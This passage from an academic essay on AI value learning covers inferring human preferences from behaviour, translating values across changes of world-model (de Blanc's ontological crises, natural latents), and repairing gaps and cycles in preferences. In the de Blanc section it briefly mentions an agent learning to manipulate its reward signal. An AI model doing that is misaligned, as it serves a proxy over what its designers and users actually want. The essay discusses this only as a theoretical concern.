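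The size of the constants depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the true pair is a single character, so the argument assumes a reasonable language, and there is no generally accepted definition of "reasonable". Theories whose programs are "about the same" length can also have very different probabilities. If each extra bit of program halves a theory's probability, a difference of ten bits gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. But the correct theory may be the one with the longer program.

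Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than those in the table. They don't prove this, but they note how much detail a good account of human irrationality would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. An account of how people plan has to include the exact size of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the conjecture is right, choosing the simplest pair would give a wrong one, and even if it is wrong, the true pair still doesn't stand out from the others.

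In physics, theories that always make the same predictions cause no practical trouble, because we can use any of them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes this point with general relativity and a rival that no data could ever distinguish from it. The choice between sets of preferences does matter, because an AI would use the chosen set to decide what to do for Fred.

With enough assumptions, we can recover a person's rewards from their behavior. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case where the information is exactly sufficient. Suppose a person can be in 10 states and has 3 possible actions in each, which makes 30 unknown rewards. The probabilities of the three actions in each state sum to 1, so observing them gives only 2 independent numbers per state, or 20 in total. If we already know the reward for one action in each state,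 20 unknown rewards remain, and we can calculate them. To do this, we also need a formula for how the person chooses, and we must assume that their beliefs about the results of their actions are correct. Fred's belief about the diamond is false, so we would misread his request for box A if we used this method.

Even knowing exactly how someone is irrational may not be enough to infer their values from their behavior. People seem to discount the future hyperbolically, which can lead them to prefer a larger, later reward over a smaller, earlier one when both are distant, then switch when the smaller one is close. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that we generally can't learn enough about such agents' rewards from their behavior to identify the best policy for them.

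Yet people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what people want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they haven't learned these from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest building a minimal set of them into AI systems. One such assumption is that programmers mostly write code that does what they want, which lets us infer that a programmer who erases a password wants it gone.

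### Purified preferences

Behavioral economists make such assumptions when they use people's choices to measure their welfare. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticizes a method that the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. Economists who use it treat a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly.

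In some cases this is easy. If two companies sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive one, hardly anyone will object to calling it a mistake. Fred's request for box A is similar. But in an experiment with coffee mugs, students who had to choose between a mug and money put a median value of $3.12 on the mug, while students who already had the mug and could sell it put a median value of $7.12 on it. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

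Infante and colleagues test the method on an imaginary person called Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is displayed more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But there may be no correct way to weigh health against enjoyment. In that case, he breaks no rule of reasoning if he also takes whichever is more prominent. He could adopt a fixed preference to be consistent, but he might have to choose it arbitrarily, and it would be hard to justify saying that Joe had it all along.

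This is a serious problem for extrapolation because SuperReasoner is roughly what Joe would be if he knew more and thought faster. Better reasoning removes mistakes, but it doesn't necessarily produce an answer when Joe's values don't contain one.

Another of their examples comes from medicine. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, who once answered a survey about medical risks. The answers conflict with expected utility theory, and Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker propose a way to correct them. A well-known pattern of choices, the Allais paradox, shows the kind of conflict they have in mind. Many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Let nothing have utility 0, $2,500,000 utility 1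 and $500,000 utility a. The first preference requires

a > 0.1 + 0.89a, so 0.11a > 0.1

The second requires 0.1 > 0.11a, which contradicts the first.

A common explanation is that the step from 99% to 100% feels larger than one from 10% to 11%. The proposed correction estimates how much each probability weighs in a person's choices and replaces these weights with the actual probabilities. This treats the person as if they were wrong about the probabilities. But as Infante and colleagues point out, the people in these studies know the probabilities, because the question states them.

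They argue that purification assumes an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. Psychology provides no evidence of such an agent. They don't object to an economist tidying up inconsistent data to fit a model, as long as the economist doesn't claim to have discovered what the person really wanted.

*The Econ Within or the Econ Above* defends purification, arguing that it doesn't need an inner agent if rationality is structural, roughly a matter of a person's attitudes fitting together, rather than a process of good reasoning. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticize. The structural defense may answer the psychological complaint, but Joe's attitudes can fit together in many ways, some favoring cake and others fruit, and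 the defense doesn't settle which of these expresses his values.

A similar complaint applies to Yudkowsky's fixed question, since he too distinguishes what people are really asking from the faulty process that answers it. But he doesn't need to assume that the question has an answer in every case, because a person might be asking a definite question about slavery but not about cake.

### MetaEthical.AI

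June Ku's MetaEthical.AI is the most explicit attempt to say how a machine could read values from a brain. Ku has written it as a computer program, but no existing computer could run it on a human being. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* explains that the program assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including adults' brains.

First, the program looks for the decision algorithm that a brain carries out, stated in terms of beliefs and preferences. The algorithm has to meet three conditions:

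- It is isomorphic to the brain's causal processes, so that its steps correspond to what happens in the brain.
- It compresses the person's behavior well, which means that it gives a short description of how they would respond to every possible input.
- It is charitable, which means that it makes the person come out as coherent and as good at pursuing their goals as possible.

These conditions deal with much of what Armstrong and Mindermann found. If changing a signal in Fred's brain changes what he chooses, a planner that ignores rewards doesn't match what causes his choices. A planner that minimizes reward is harder to exclude. Suppose the signal is stronger for the option that Fred chooses. We can interpret it as how much he wants each option, or as how much he dislikes it, with a planner that seeks out what he dislikes. Both interpretations match the same causes and are about equally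 short. Only charity favors the first, so charity is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Charity would have to be limited in some way, because the most charitable account of Fred's request might be that he wanted box A for itself.

One commenter objected that a brain's internal structure doesn't determine what its goals are about. For example, a thermostat has a metal spring that opens or closes a switch, and whether we should say the thermostat aims to warm or cool the room depends on whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku replied that very simple systems represent only their own sensory states, but that a person can also think about the outside world, because we explain their brain's workings better if we attribute to it thoughts such as "the cause of this sensation". The commenter then asked for whom the explanation is better, since a being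 that could track every particle in someone's brain could predict that person without mentioning beliefs or desires.

The second step is extrapolation. People have preferences about what to value and how to decide, and Ku calls the standards behind these preferences higher-order decision criteria. The program simulates many possible continuations of a person and combines their values. It gives more weight to continuations that better satisfy the person's own criteria and less to those in which other influences have distorted the person's values. Ku calls the absence of such distortion agential identity, which is meant to ensure that the resulting values are the person's own.

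Another commenter asked how to tell what counts as a distortion, since one person's bias may be another person's taste. Much of what makes people individuals might look like distortion compared with a perfect reasoner. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's higher-order criteria. Ku expects noise, biases and mere associations to count, but they aren't part of the definition. Ku also doesn't compare people with a universal standard, so two people can reflect well and still end up with different values.

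This answer defines distortion. It also explains why it would be a distortion for a surgeon to secretly give Fred values that he could have reached by reflection, since those changes wouldn't come from Fred's own criteria. But it depends on finding the right criteria in the first step. Reducing Fred's hatred is part of the extrapolation if the program interprets him as wanting to hate less, but a distortion if it interprets this wish as only an association he picked up from his neighbors. Chappell's question applies to this choice too, and Ku's answer is to pick the interpretation that best combines causal match, brevity and charity.

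## Translating values into a new model of the world

Learning where the diamond is changes Fred's probabilities but not how he describes outcomes. Some knowledge changes the descriptions too. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who wants the spirits of his ancestors to be content. After years of education, his model of the world contains brains, cells and atoms but no spirits, and his old utility function gives no number to any state described in those terms. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology here is the set of states or objects it uses to model the world.

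If the meaning of Fred's values is a function on old states, the condition m(E(v)) = m(v) fails trivially, because no function on new states can equal it. Comparing the two meanings requires first specifying which new states correspond to which old ones, just as some compiler theorems require a relation between source and target traces.

### De Blanc's map

De Blanc gives the example of an artificial agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. Its programmers can define that goal in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, in which case the definition no longer applies. The programmers could avoid this problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same whatever model it uses. De Blanc rejects this because programmers care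 about what the agent does to the world. An input such as a reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

He proposes a map φ from new states to old ones. To find the value of a new state, look up the value of the old state it corresponds to. The correspondence can be uncertain, so φ gives each new state y a probability for each old state x, and the new utility is an average:

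U₁(y) = Σₓ φ(x | y) · U₀(x)

Any φ produces a new utility function that matches the old one in this sense, so the equation alone guarantees nothing. De Blanc therefore needs a reason for choosing φ that doesn't depend on the result. He requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on their states' names. If the models differ only in those names, φ should match them exactly, and if they are otherwise nearly identical, φ should match them almost exactly.

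The models are machines with finitely many hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the machine moves to a new state, and the agent observes something. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. Subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

De Blanc combines bisimulation, in which each system can mimic the other, with a measure of how far apart two sets of predictions are. He uses φ to translate from new to old and a second map, written ψ here, to translate back. To predict what an action does in the new model, one can translate the current state into old terms, apply the action there and translate the result back. The prediction should agree with the new model's own, and the same should hold with the models exchanged:

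ψT₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ and φT₁ˣψ ≈ T₀ˣ

The models should also predict similar observations:

A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ψ ≈ A₀

De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). It is zero if q equals p. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 bit if p is certain of something to which q gives probability 0.5. He then looks for the φ and ψ that minimize the total:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

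The two observation terms follow de Blanc's explanation in words. His printed formula has an extra map in each term, which makes the matrix dimensions incompatible.

### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tries the method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map de Blanc found gives these probabilities:

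| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utility function is 1 for old cell 4 and 0 elsewhere, so the last row of the table gives the new utilities. New cell 5 gets 1 and the others get 0. The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect.

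De Blanc doesn't try other goals, but the table covers them too. If the agent wants to stand in old cell 3, the third row gives the new utilities, which are 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. The agent should go to new cell 4, and new cell 3 is worth about half as much.

The translation of old cell 3 is harder to assess because it depends on why the programmers chose that cell. Old cell 3 was both third from the left and next to the right end, but in the longer corridor these are different cells. The map matches it more strongly to the cell next to the right end, because a single move from there brings the agent to a place it can recognize, as it did from old cell 3. If the programmers chose the cell because something is buried two moves from the left end, the agent will go to the wrong place. The two models don't contain the programmers' reason, so no method that compares only the models can take it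 into account.

The translation also loses the most at the extra cell, new cell 3. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the end cells, but new cell 3 comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276, and otherwise it almost always comes back as one of its neighbors.

De Blanc searched for the map by hill-climbing, which starts from a random map and makes small improvements until no small change helps. He found several of these stopping points, called local optima, and the table shows the best of ten runs. An agent whose search stopped at another optimum could end up with different values. CompCert's developers also have to find a relation between source and target states, but they then prove that it holds at every step. De Blanc has a score for how well a map fits, but no proof that the best of his ten runs found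 the best possible map.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter objects that choosing a new ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems that specific algorithms are premature. De Blanc might not disagree, since he calls his own method ad hoc, says it is impractical for large models, and hopes to open the question. Another commenter asks why he uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which changes if the two distributions trade places. De Blanc adds up the divergences for translation in both directions, so the total stays the same if the models trade places. But the choice of divergence still affects which errors count most. A translated prediction that rules out something possible gets an infinite penalty, while one that includes a superfluous possibility may get only a small one.

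### States that differ only in value

A map that scores perfectly can still reverse an agent's values. Suppose Fred's old model has two states, one where a sealed case contains a diamond and one where it contains a glass copy. The two look the same, and he can't change or find out which stone is there. The diamond is worth 1 to him and the glass 0. His new model also has two states, one for a lattice of carbon and one for glass.

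De Blanc's criterion gives a score of zero, the best possible, to the map that matches carbon with diamond and glass with glass. It also gives zero to the map that matches carbon with glass and glass with diamond, because both maps predict that the case will look the same tomorrow and de Blanc disregards the names of the states. Under the second map, Fred's new utility function is 1 for glass and 0 for diamond.

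If the new model has only one state for a sealed case, the best map splits that state evenly between the two old states, and the case is worth 0.5 whatever it contains. Someone who wants an accurate and simple model has no reason to keep a distinction that never affects any observation, even if that distinction is all Fred cares about.

If Fred could open the case and scratch the stone, the two states would lead to different observations, and the reversed map would score worse. The problem arises only for differences that no available action would reveal. But people care about many such differences, including whether people they will never meet are happy.

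A finer model can cause problems even when the map is correct. Suppose an agent's old model has ten positions on a line, worth 0 to 9, and its new model divides each into ten. If φ sends each new position to the old one that contains it, then positions 40 to 49 are all worth 4, and an agent at 40 has no reason to move to 49. A map with graded probabilities could smooth out these steps, but it should do so only if the agent cared about progress within a position, which can't be determined from the old utility function.

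### Keeping the old model

An agent may not need to translate its values. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has pointed out that if an agent's hypotheses and utility function use the same fixed ontology, it can't abandon that ontology. It will either grow more confused or explain its new observations in the old terms. Its utility function will still apply, but may no longer describe what its designers had in mind.

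Arbital's *Ontology identification* describes an agent that considers only universes made of classical atoms and tries to maximize the amount of diamond. In a quantum world, its best explanation of what it sees might be a classical universe containing a machine that simulates quantum physics. It would then count the atoms of the imagined machine and give no value to ordinary diamonds. So an extrapolation can leave the utility function unchanged and still fail to preserve what the function was meant to value.

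Wei Dai (2012) argues in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* that people mostly keep their old model too. Dai describes a robot that collects spare change around the house and models the world as everyday objects. When a prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics, the robot's utility function receives inputs of the wrong kind and the robot crashes. People who learn physics don't crash, because they still think in terms of themselves, other people and inanimate things. They use physics for particular predictions, and never have to decide which movements of particles constitute pain.

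Dai doubts that this will work in a future where people have many copies of themselves or merge into groups without clear boundaries. The everyday model would no longer give answers for an extrapolation that reaches that far. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* offers loss of faith in God as a clear human example of a crisis, but Dai considers it mild at most, because removing gods from a world of gods, people and matter changes it much less than replacing everything with particles. Dai also thinks there may be no translation principled enough to satisfy people who dislike moral arbitrariness, since evolution put our everyday model together piecemeal. One commenter replies that the requirements are too few, since plenty of translations would have the robot still collecting coins in the house it came from.

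Another commenter suggests running two processes from a person's head in sequence, one that turns the world into a mental map and one that turns the map into a value judgment. This gives a judgment about the physical world without translating anything. But it also preserves Fred's mistakes. His map has the diamond in box A, so this method would rate giving him box A as good. It would also rate a perfect glass copy as highly as a diamond. Removing such errors requires knowing what the map was supposed to represent, which was the original question.

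### Rescuing the utility function

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that when X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default feel about Y the way we felt about X. The article imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair that the universe contains no real warmth, or they could conclude that the moving particles are the warmth and that a warm summer is as good as they thought.

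The article presents this translation of values as a norm that consistency doesn't require. It compares three agents. The first is confused and feels torn about warmth, the second has lost all feeling about it, and the third values the motion of particles the way the first valued warmth. The second and third are both free of conflict, and neither has any reason to become the other. The first could settle into either state, so the article can only appeal to the first agent's present, unsettled intuitions, which favor the third.

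Requiring utilities to be preserved would also exclude the second agent, since a function that gives every state the same value can't match one that gave summer and winter different values. But this requirement assumes that states of moving particles should inherit the values of warm and cold days, which the second agent denies.

The rule gets more complicated when the person's old values depended on a false theory. In the 18th century, many scientists thought heat was a fluid called caloric. Arbital recommends that someone who came to value caloric go back to the feeling about warmth that came before the theory and translate that, rather than look for the most similar fluid that exists. Similarly, someone who defined goodness as what God wants, and then stopped believing in God, can return to the moral feelings that made the definition attractive.

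It is less clear what to do with moral theories that don't rest on a factual error. Arbital's example is Alice, who believes in private property and then realizes that property is made of atoms. She could drop the idea of ownership, apply her theory to atoms, or go back to her feelings about ownership and start again. The article leaves open whether an extrapolation should preserve explicit moral theories wherever it reasonably can, only those that people reached by solid reasoning, or none of them.

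Belief in souls that God created equal helped bring about opposition to slavery, so going back to the feelings people had before any false beliefs might also remove the conviction that everyone has rights. But many explicit theories are incoherent or cruel. The article considers letting one person look at the results of each rule and reject any that horrify them, but notes that ancient Greeks might have recoiled from a future where people think little of a glorious death in battle.

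Somebody has to decide which stage of a person's thinking is the source before anyone can prove that the translation preserves it.

### When one concept becomes two

Heat is a convenient example because the old concept corresponds closely to one thing in the new model. Arbital also considers people who valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as the same warmth, then learned from physics and chemistry that the two are different. By default they would keep valuing both, but learning how different they are might give people a reason to stop valuing one.

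The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for changes of model in which old concepts stop fitting the world as they did. One of his examples is contraception. People used to have something like a combined value of having children and enjoying sex, and contraception made it possible to have the second without the first. Many people today consider separating the two faithful to what people had always valued. Armstrong notes that some still disagree strongly, and that a survey taken before contraception would have produced mixed answers. He suspects that after such changes, we call whatever survived our true values. If he is right, people's feeling that they kept their values through past changes of worldview is poor evidence that they did.

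Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) complains that writers usually choose examples in which it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. It instead describes a scenario that Bayesian Investor doesn't know how to resolve. Relativity also provides a hard case, because a traveler's clock and a clock on Earth can record different amounts of time. Suppose someone wants to maximize years of happiness, and a happy traveler flies at 80% of the speed of light. Ten years pass on Earth while six pass on the ship. If Earth years count, the trip adds ten years of happiness, and it would be good to send happy people on fast trips. If the traveler's own years count, each Earth year in flight adds only 0.6 years of happiness, so with a deadline fixed on Earth, it would be better to keep everyone at home. At everyday speeds the two measures are almost exactly equal, so the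 person's earlier choices don't show which one they valued.

### The pointers problem

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* traces these difficulties to one source. People's values depend mainly on latent variables, which are things in their models that they infer and never observe directly. People see only patterns of light, from which they infer trees or happy friends. Yet they want their friends to be happy, not just to look happy. Wentworth finds it hard to see how the inputs to someone's values can be both actual states of the world and high-level objects that may not exist, though they seem to be both. His example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts and wants the ghosts to really be happy.

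An AI trying to help such a person can use either the person's model, which may make false predictions, or its own better model, in which the things the person values may not be defined. Wentworth's "pointers problem" is the problem of finding what in the world, if anything, a person's latent variables correspond to.

Asking people what they value doesn't avoid the translation problem. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and learns from how they rank them. A massacre in a distant country lowers a world's rank only if the pictures show it, so the AI may learn that the person prefers unreported massacres to reported ones. To call this a mistake, we need some idea of what the ranking was meant to estimate. Watching behavior has a similar limit, since people's choices don't reveal how much they value the happiness of strangers whom those choices can't affect.

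Wentworth thinks some latent variables do correspond to something in the world. For example, trees form a pattern that recurs across the Earth, and we can learn about other trees by examining one. Even an alien with a very different model could notice this pattern.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a concept like this is certain to survive a change of model. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants to be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob uses. Two conditions matter:

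- *Mediation.* Once the latent variable is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂, and X₂ none about X₁.
- *Redundancy.* Each of X₁ and X₂ is enough, on its own, to determine the latent variable.

A latent variable that meets both conditions is called natural. An example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are two separate regions of the gas. Measuring either region gives the temperature almost exactly, and once the temperature is known, the detailed motions in one region give almost no information about those in the other.

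If Bob's variable Λ′ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Alice's variable Λ is natural, then Λ is a function of Λ′. By redundancy, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Once Λ′ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. Each value of Λ′ therefore allows only one value of Λ.

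Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latent variables come with the guarantee. Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's variable is a function of whatever Bob uses, it must then be a function of X₁ alone. Bob might also use X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₂ alone too, which is what redundancy requires.

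The theorem is about concepts, but it has a simple consequence for values. If Fred's old utility function U₀ depends only on a natural latent variable Λ, and his new model explains the same parts of the world with Λ′, then Λ = g(Λ′) for some function g, and his new utility function can be

U₁(Λ′) = U₀(g(Λ′))

This has the same form as de Blanc's translation, but the function g is certain to exist, and only the old concept has to be natural.

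The result also holds approximately, with errors measured in bits. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. The second batch almost always determines the first batch's majority, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. This error is small for concepts but may not be for values. Something that happens once in a thousand cases contributes only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty, so a translation can omit it completely and stay well within 0.12 bits, even if it is what Fred fears most.

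Human values don't obviously meet the theorem's assumptions. The first is that both models make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. X₁ and X₂ need not cover everything. The hunter-gatherer and his educated successor might agree about fire and rain, but they won't agree about events that the hunter-gatherer attributes to spirits.

Mediation is also a hard condition to meet. For friendship to mediate between how two people act this year and how they act next year, it would have to account for everything that connects their behavior in the two years, including their jobs and where they live. A richer concept could account for all of this, but it would no longer be friendship. Wentworth and Lorell note that some pairs X₁ and X₂ have no natural latent variable.

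Redundancy conflicts with the cases that make the pointers problem hard. If X₁ and X₂ are things Fred can observe, neither determines whether a stranger he will never meet is happy. If they include the stranger's brain, they might determine it, but the hunter-gatherer makes no predictions about brains, so the two models can't make matching predictions about them.

*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) says that work on natural latents mostly uses examples like gases, dogs and trees, and very rarely friendship, loyalty or goodness. It proposes harder test cases, including monogamy and consciousness. Commenters add honesty, and one argues that its definition includes a value judgment. An ambush in war deceives the enemy, but people hesitate to call it dishonest, partly because they may not think it wrong. Two people could agree on everything that happened in an ambush and everything that would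 follow from it, and still disagree about whether it was dishonest.

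## Repairing values that conflict or have gaps

Everyone's values have gaps and conflicts. Fred may have no view about some choices and contradictory views about others. Extrapolation is supposed to help with both problems, but to do so it has to add something to his values or take something away.

### Gaps

Suppose Fred prefers a diamond to a ruby but has never compared either with a month by the sea. His preferences form a partial order. They contain no circles, and if he prefers x to y and y to z then he prefers x to z, but some pairs have no ranking. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that we can always extend such an order to rank every pair without changing the existing rankings.

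The proof is short if the list of options is finite. Pick an unranked pair, x and y, and put x above y. To keep the order consistent, put x and everything Fred prefers to x above y and everything he likes less than y. This could create a circle only if Fred already preferred y to x, in which case the pair would have had a ranking. Then do the same with the next unranked pair until none are left. (Infinite lists require an extra assumption, such as the axiom of choice.)

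Fred's order has three completions (complete rankings that agree with his preferences), because the month by the sea can come first, second or last. Let the meaning of his values be the set of these completions. The set preserves his preferences, since Fred prefers x to y exactly when every ranking in it puts x above y. Extrapolating to one of the three rankings shrinks the set without emptying it, so it is a refinement.

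Any completion passes this test. If Fred has never compared any of ten options, there are 3,628,800 ways to rank them without ties, and a procedure that picked a ranking at random would pass as easily as a procedure that gave him time to think.

### When a gap is a verdict

Drawing from a hat seems harmless if Fred has never considered the question. But he may have considered it at length and concluded that neither option is better. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, discusses the choice between a career in accounting and one in skydiving. If Fred thinks the two careers are equally good, he should think that a slightly higher salary would make accounting the better choice. He may well deny this, and then he can't think the careers are equally good, even though he thinks neither is better. Chang calls this the small-improvement argument.

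Some philosophers conclude that such options are incommensurable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes two senses of the term. In the weaker sense, oatmeal may be clearly better than cereal for breakfast, but nobody can say how much better. In the stronger sense, which Joseph Raz uses, the options can't even be ranked. Even the weaker sense limits what an extrapolation may add, because a utility function would assign a size to Fred's preference for oatmeal.

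Chang thinks the two careers are comparable because they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Her other argument starts with a dreadful accounting job, which is plainly worse than skydiving and therefore comparable with it. Suppose the job improves a little at a time until it is good. It would be strange for one small improvement to make the two careers incomparable, so she concludes that the good job is comparable with skydiving too. Critics reply that this resembles the paradox of the heap, where removing one grain of sand never seems to make a difference.

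This disagreement matters little for completions. If Fred has concluded that accounting is neither better nor worse than skydiving, nor equally good, every complete ranking contradicts him, even one that allows ties. If he had never thought about careers, his partial order would be the same, but any completion would be compatible with his values. We can distinguish these cases only if the meaning of a person's values includes which pairs they have considered, as well as which they have ranked.

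Chang also describes philosophers who think that one of the careers is better or that they are equal, but that people can't tell which is true. If they are right, only one completion is correct, and choosing at random may not pick it.

Some people think gaps need repairing because they can leave a person worse off. Suppose Fred has the accounting job with the higher salary. He doesn't consider skydiving worse, so he switches to it. Later he switches to accounting at the lower salary, which he doesn't consider worse than skydiving. He now has a job that is worse by his own standards than the one he started with. But he can prevent this without ranking the careers, by refusing any option that is worse than one he has already given up. An extrapolation could give him this rule instead of repairing the gap.

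### Preferences that go in a circle

Fred may also contradict himself. Suppose he would rather live on the hill than in the forest, in the forest than on the coast, and on the coast than on the hill. People can get into such a circle by following a rule that looks sensible. Say Fred rates the food at 3 on the coast, 2 in the forest and 1 on the hill, while the hill is the safest place and the coast the most dangerous. He chooses by food unless the ratings differ by only 1, in which case he chooses by safety. He then picks the hill over the forest and the forest over the coast for safety, but the coast over the hill for food. The psychologist Amos Tversky found such circles in experiments where people chose between gambles.

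No complete ranking agrees with all three of Fred's preferences, so the set of rankings that served as the meaning of his values is now empty. No extrapolation can refine it, because a refinement has to leave at least one member. Any complete ranking must reverse at least one preference, and reversing any one of them is enough to restore order:

| Preference reversed | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
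| Hill over forest | Forest, coast, hill |
| Forest over coast | Coast, hill, forest |
| Coast over hill | Hill, forest, coast |

Each repair reverses one preference and puts a different place first. A rule that uses only Fred's preferences has no basis for choosing among the repairs, because all three places have the same role in the circle. If we rename the hill "forest", the forest "coast" and the coast "hill", we get the same three preferences, but the ranking that began with the hill now begins with the forest. Deleting a preference instead of reversing it doesn't help. If we delete "coast over hill", the other two preferences still imply that the hill is better than the coast.

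More information about Fred might break the tie. If he would walk ten miles to satisfy either of two of the preferences but only one mile to satisfy the third, we could reverse the third. This assumes that the weakest preference is the mistaken one, which may be false.

We could also look at Fred's reasons for his preferences, which counting reversals ignores. Ranking by safety alone gives hill, forest, coast, which reverses one of his preferences. Ranking by food alone gives coast, forest, hill, which reverses two. But Fred considers food first and turns to safety only when the food is about the same, so the food ranking may be more faithful to what he cares about, even though it reverses more of his preferences.

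### Containing a conflict

A C compiler may do anything with a program whose behavior is undefined. Similarly, in classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. If we treated Fred's circle the same way, an extrapolation could give him any values and still count as correct.

Few people would accept this for a person. C programmers can rewrite a program that has undefined behavior, but Fred didn't write his values and may not know that they conflict. Nearly everyone has some inconsistent preferences, so the rule would leave almost everyone with almost no protection. Fred's preferences about where to live are circular, but he still has clear views about being robbed. Yudkowsky wants an orderly shutdown if an extrapolation becomes too chaotic, which would be a much better response but wouldn't repair the conflict.

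Another approach is to contain the conflict. Two options are entangled if a chain of Fred's preferences leads from one to the other and back. The hill, the forest and the coast are entangled. If Fred prefers all three to the desert, the desert isn't entangled with them, because no chain leads from it to any of the others. If we group entangled options together, preferences between groups can't form a circle, since a circle through two groups would have made them a single group. We can therefore require an extrapolation to keep every preference between groups and change only preferences within a group. All three repairs meet this condition, because they leave the desert last.

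But a group can be very large. Suppose Fred ranks ten places from best to worst, except that he prefers the tenth to the first. All ten then belong to one group, so the condition protects none of his preferences, even though reversing that last preference would remove every circle. Reversing as few preferences as possible works well here, but it doesn't determine which of the three repairs to make for the hill, the forest and the coast.

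Conflicts involving principles are even harder to contain. Fred's belief that hatred never justifies killing applies to everyone he might come to hate, so a conflict between it and his desires could affect much more than his plan for Steve. Some repairs should also extend beyond the original conflict. Suppose Fred thinks that promises to neighbors are binding and promises to strangers aren't, then notices he can't justify the difference. If he decides to keep all his promises, he changes his mind about strangers, even though his earlier preferences about them weren't circular. A rule that protected everything outside a circle would forbid this change. To allow it, we need another reason to think the new values have authority over the old ones.

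### Enoch's challenge

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, raises this question for theories on which a person's idealized attitudes make things good or give them reasons to act. In Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, David Sobel sets out the argument in detail before replying to it. Applied to what is good for a person, it runs as follows:

1. On these theories, something is good for a person because they would want it under ideal conditions. Their idealized desires don't just indicate what is already good for them.
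2. The usual reasons for holding such a theory concern the person as they are. Railton wants a person's good to suit that person, and Bernard Williams wants reasons for action to be able to explain what people do. This gives actual desires the first claim to authority.
3. Actual desires often lead to implausible results, so the theories replace them with idealized ones. This replacement needs a justification.
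4. Normally, we improve a procedure to make it more accurate. We put a fresh battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, any reading would be correct, and we would have no such reason to change the battery. These theories can't appeal to accuracy, because they don't recognize any facts about what is good for a person that are independent of the person's desires.
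5. Plausible results aren't enough of a justification, since many different theories could produce them.
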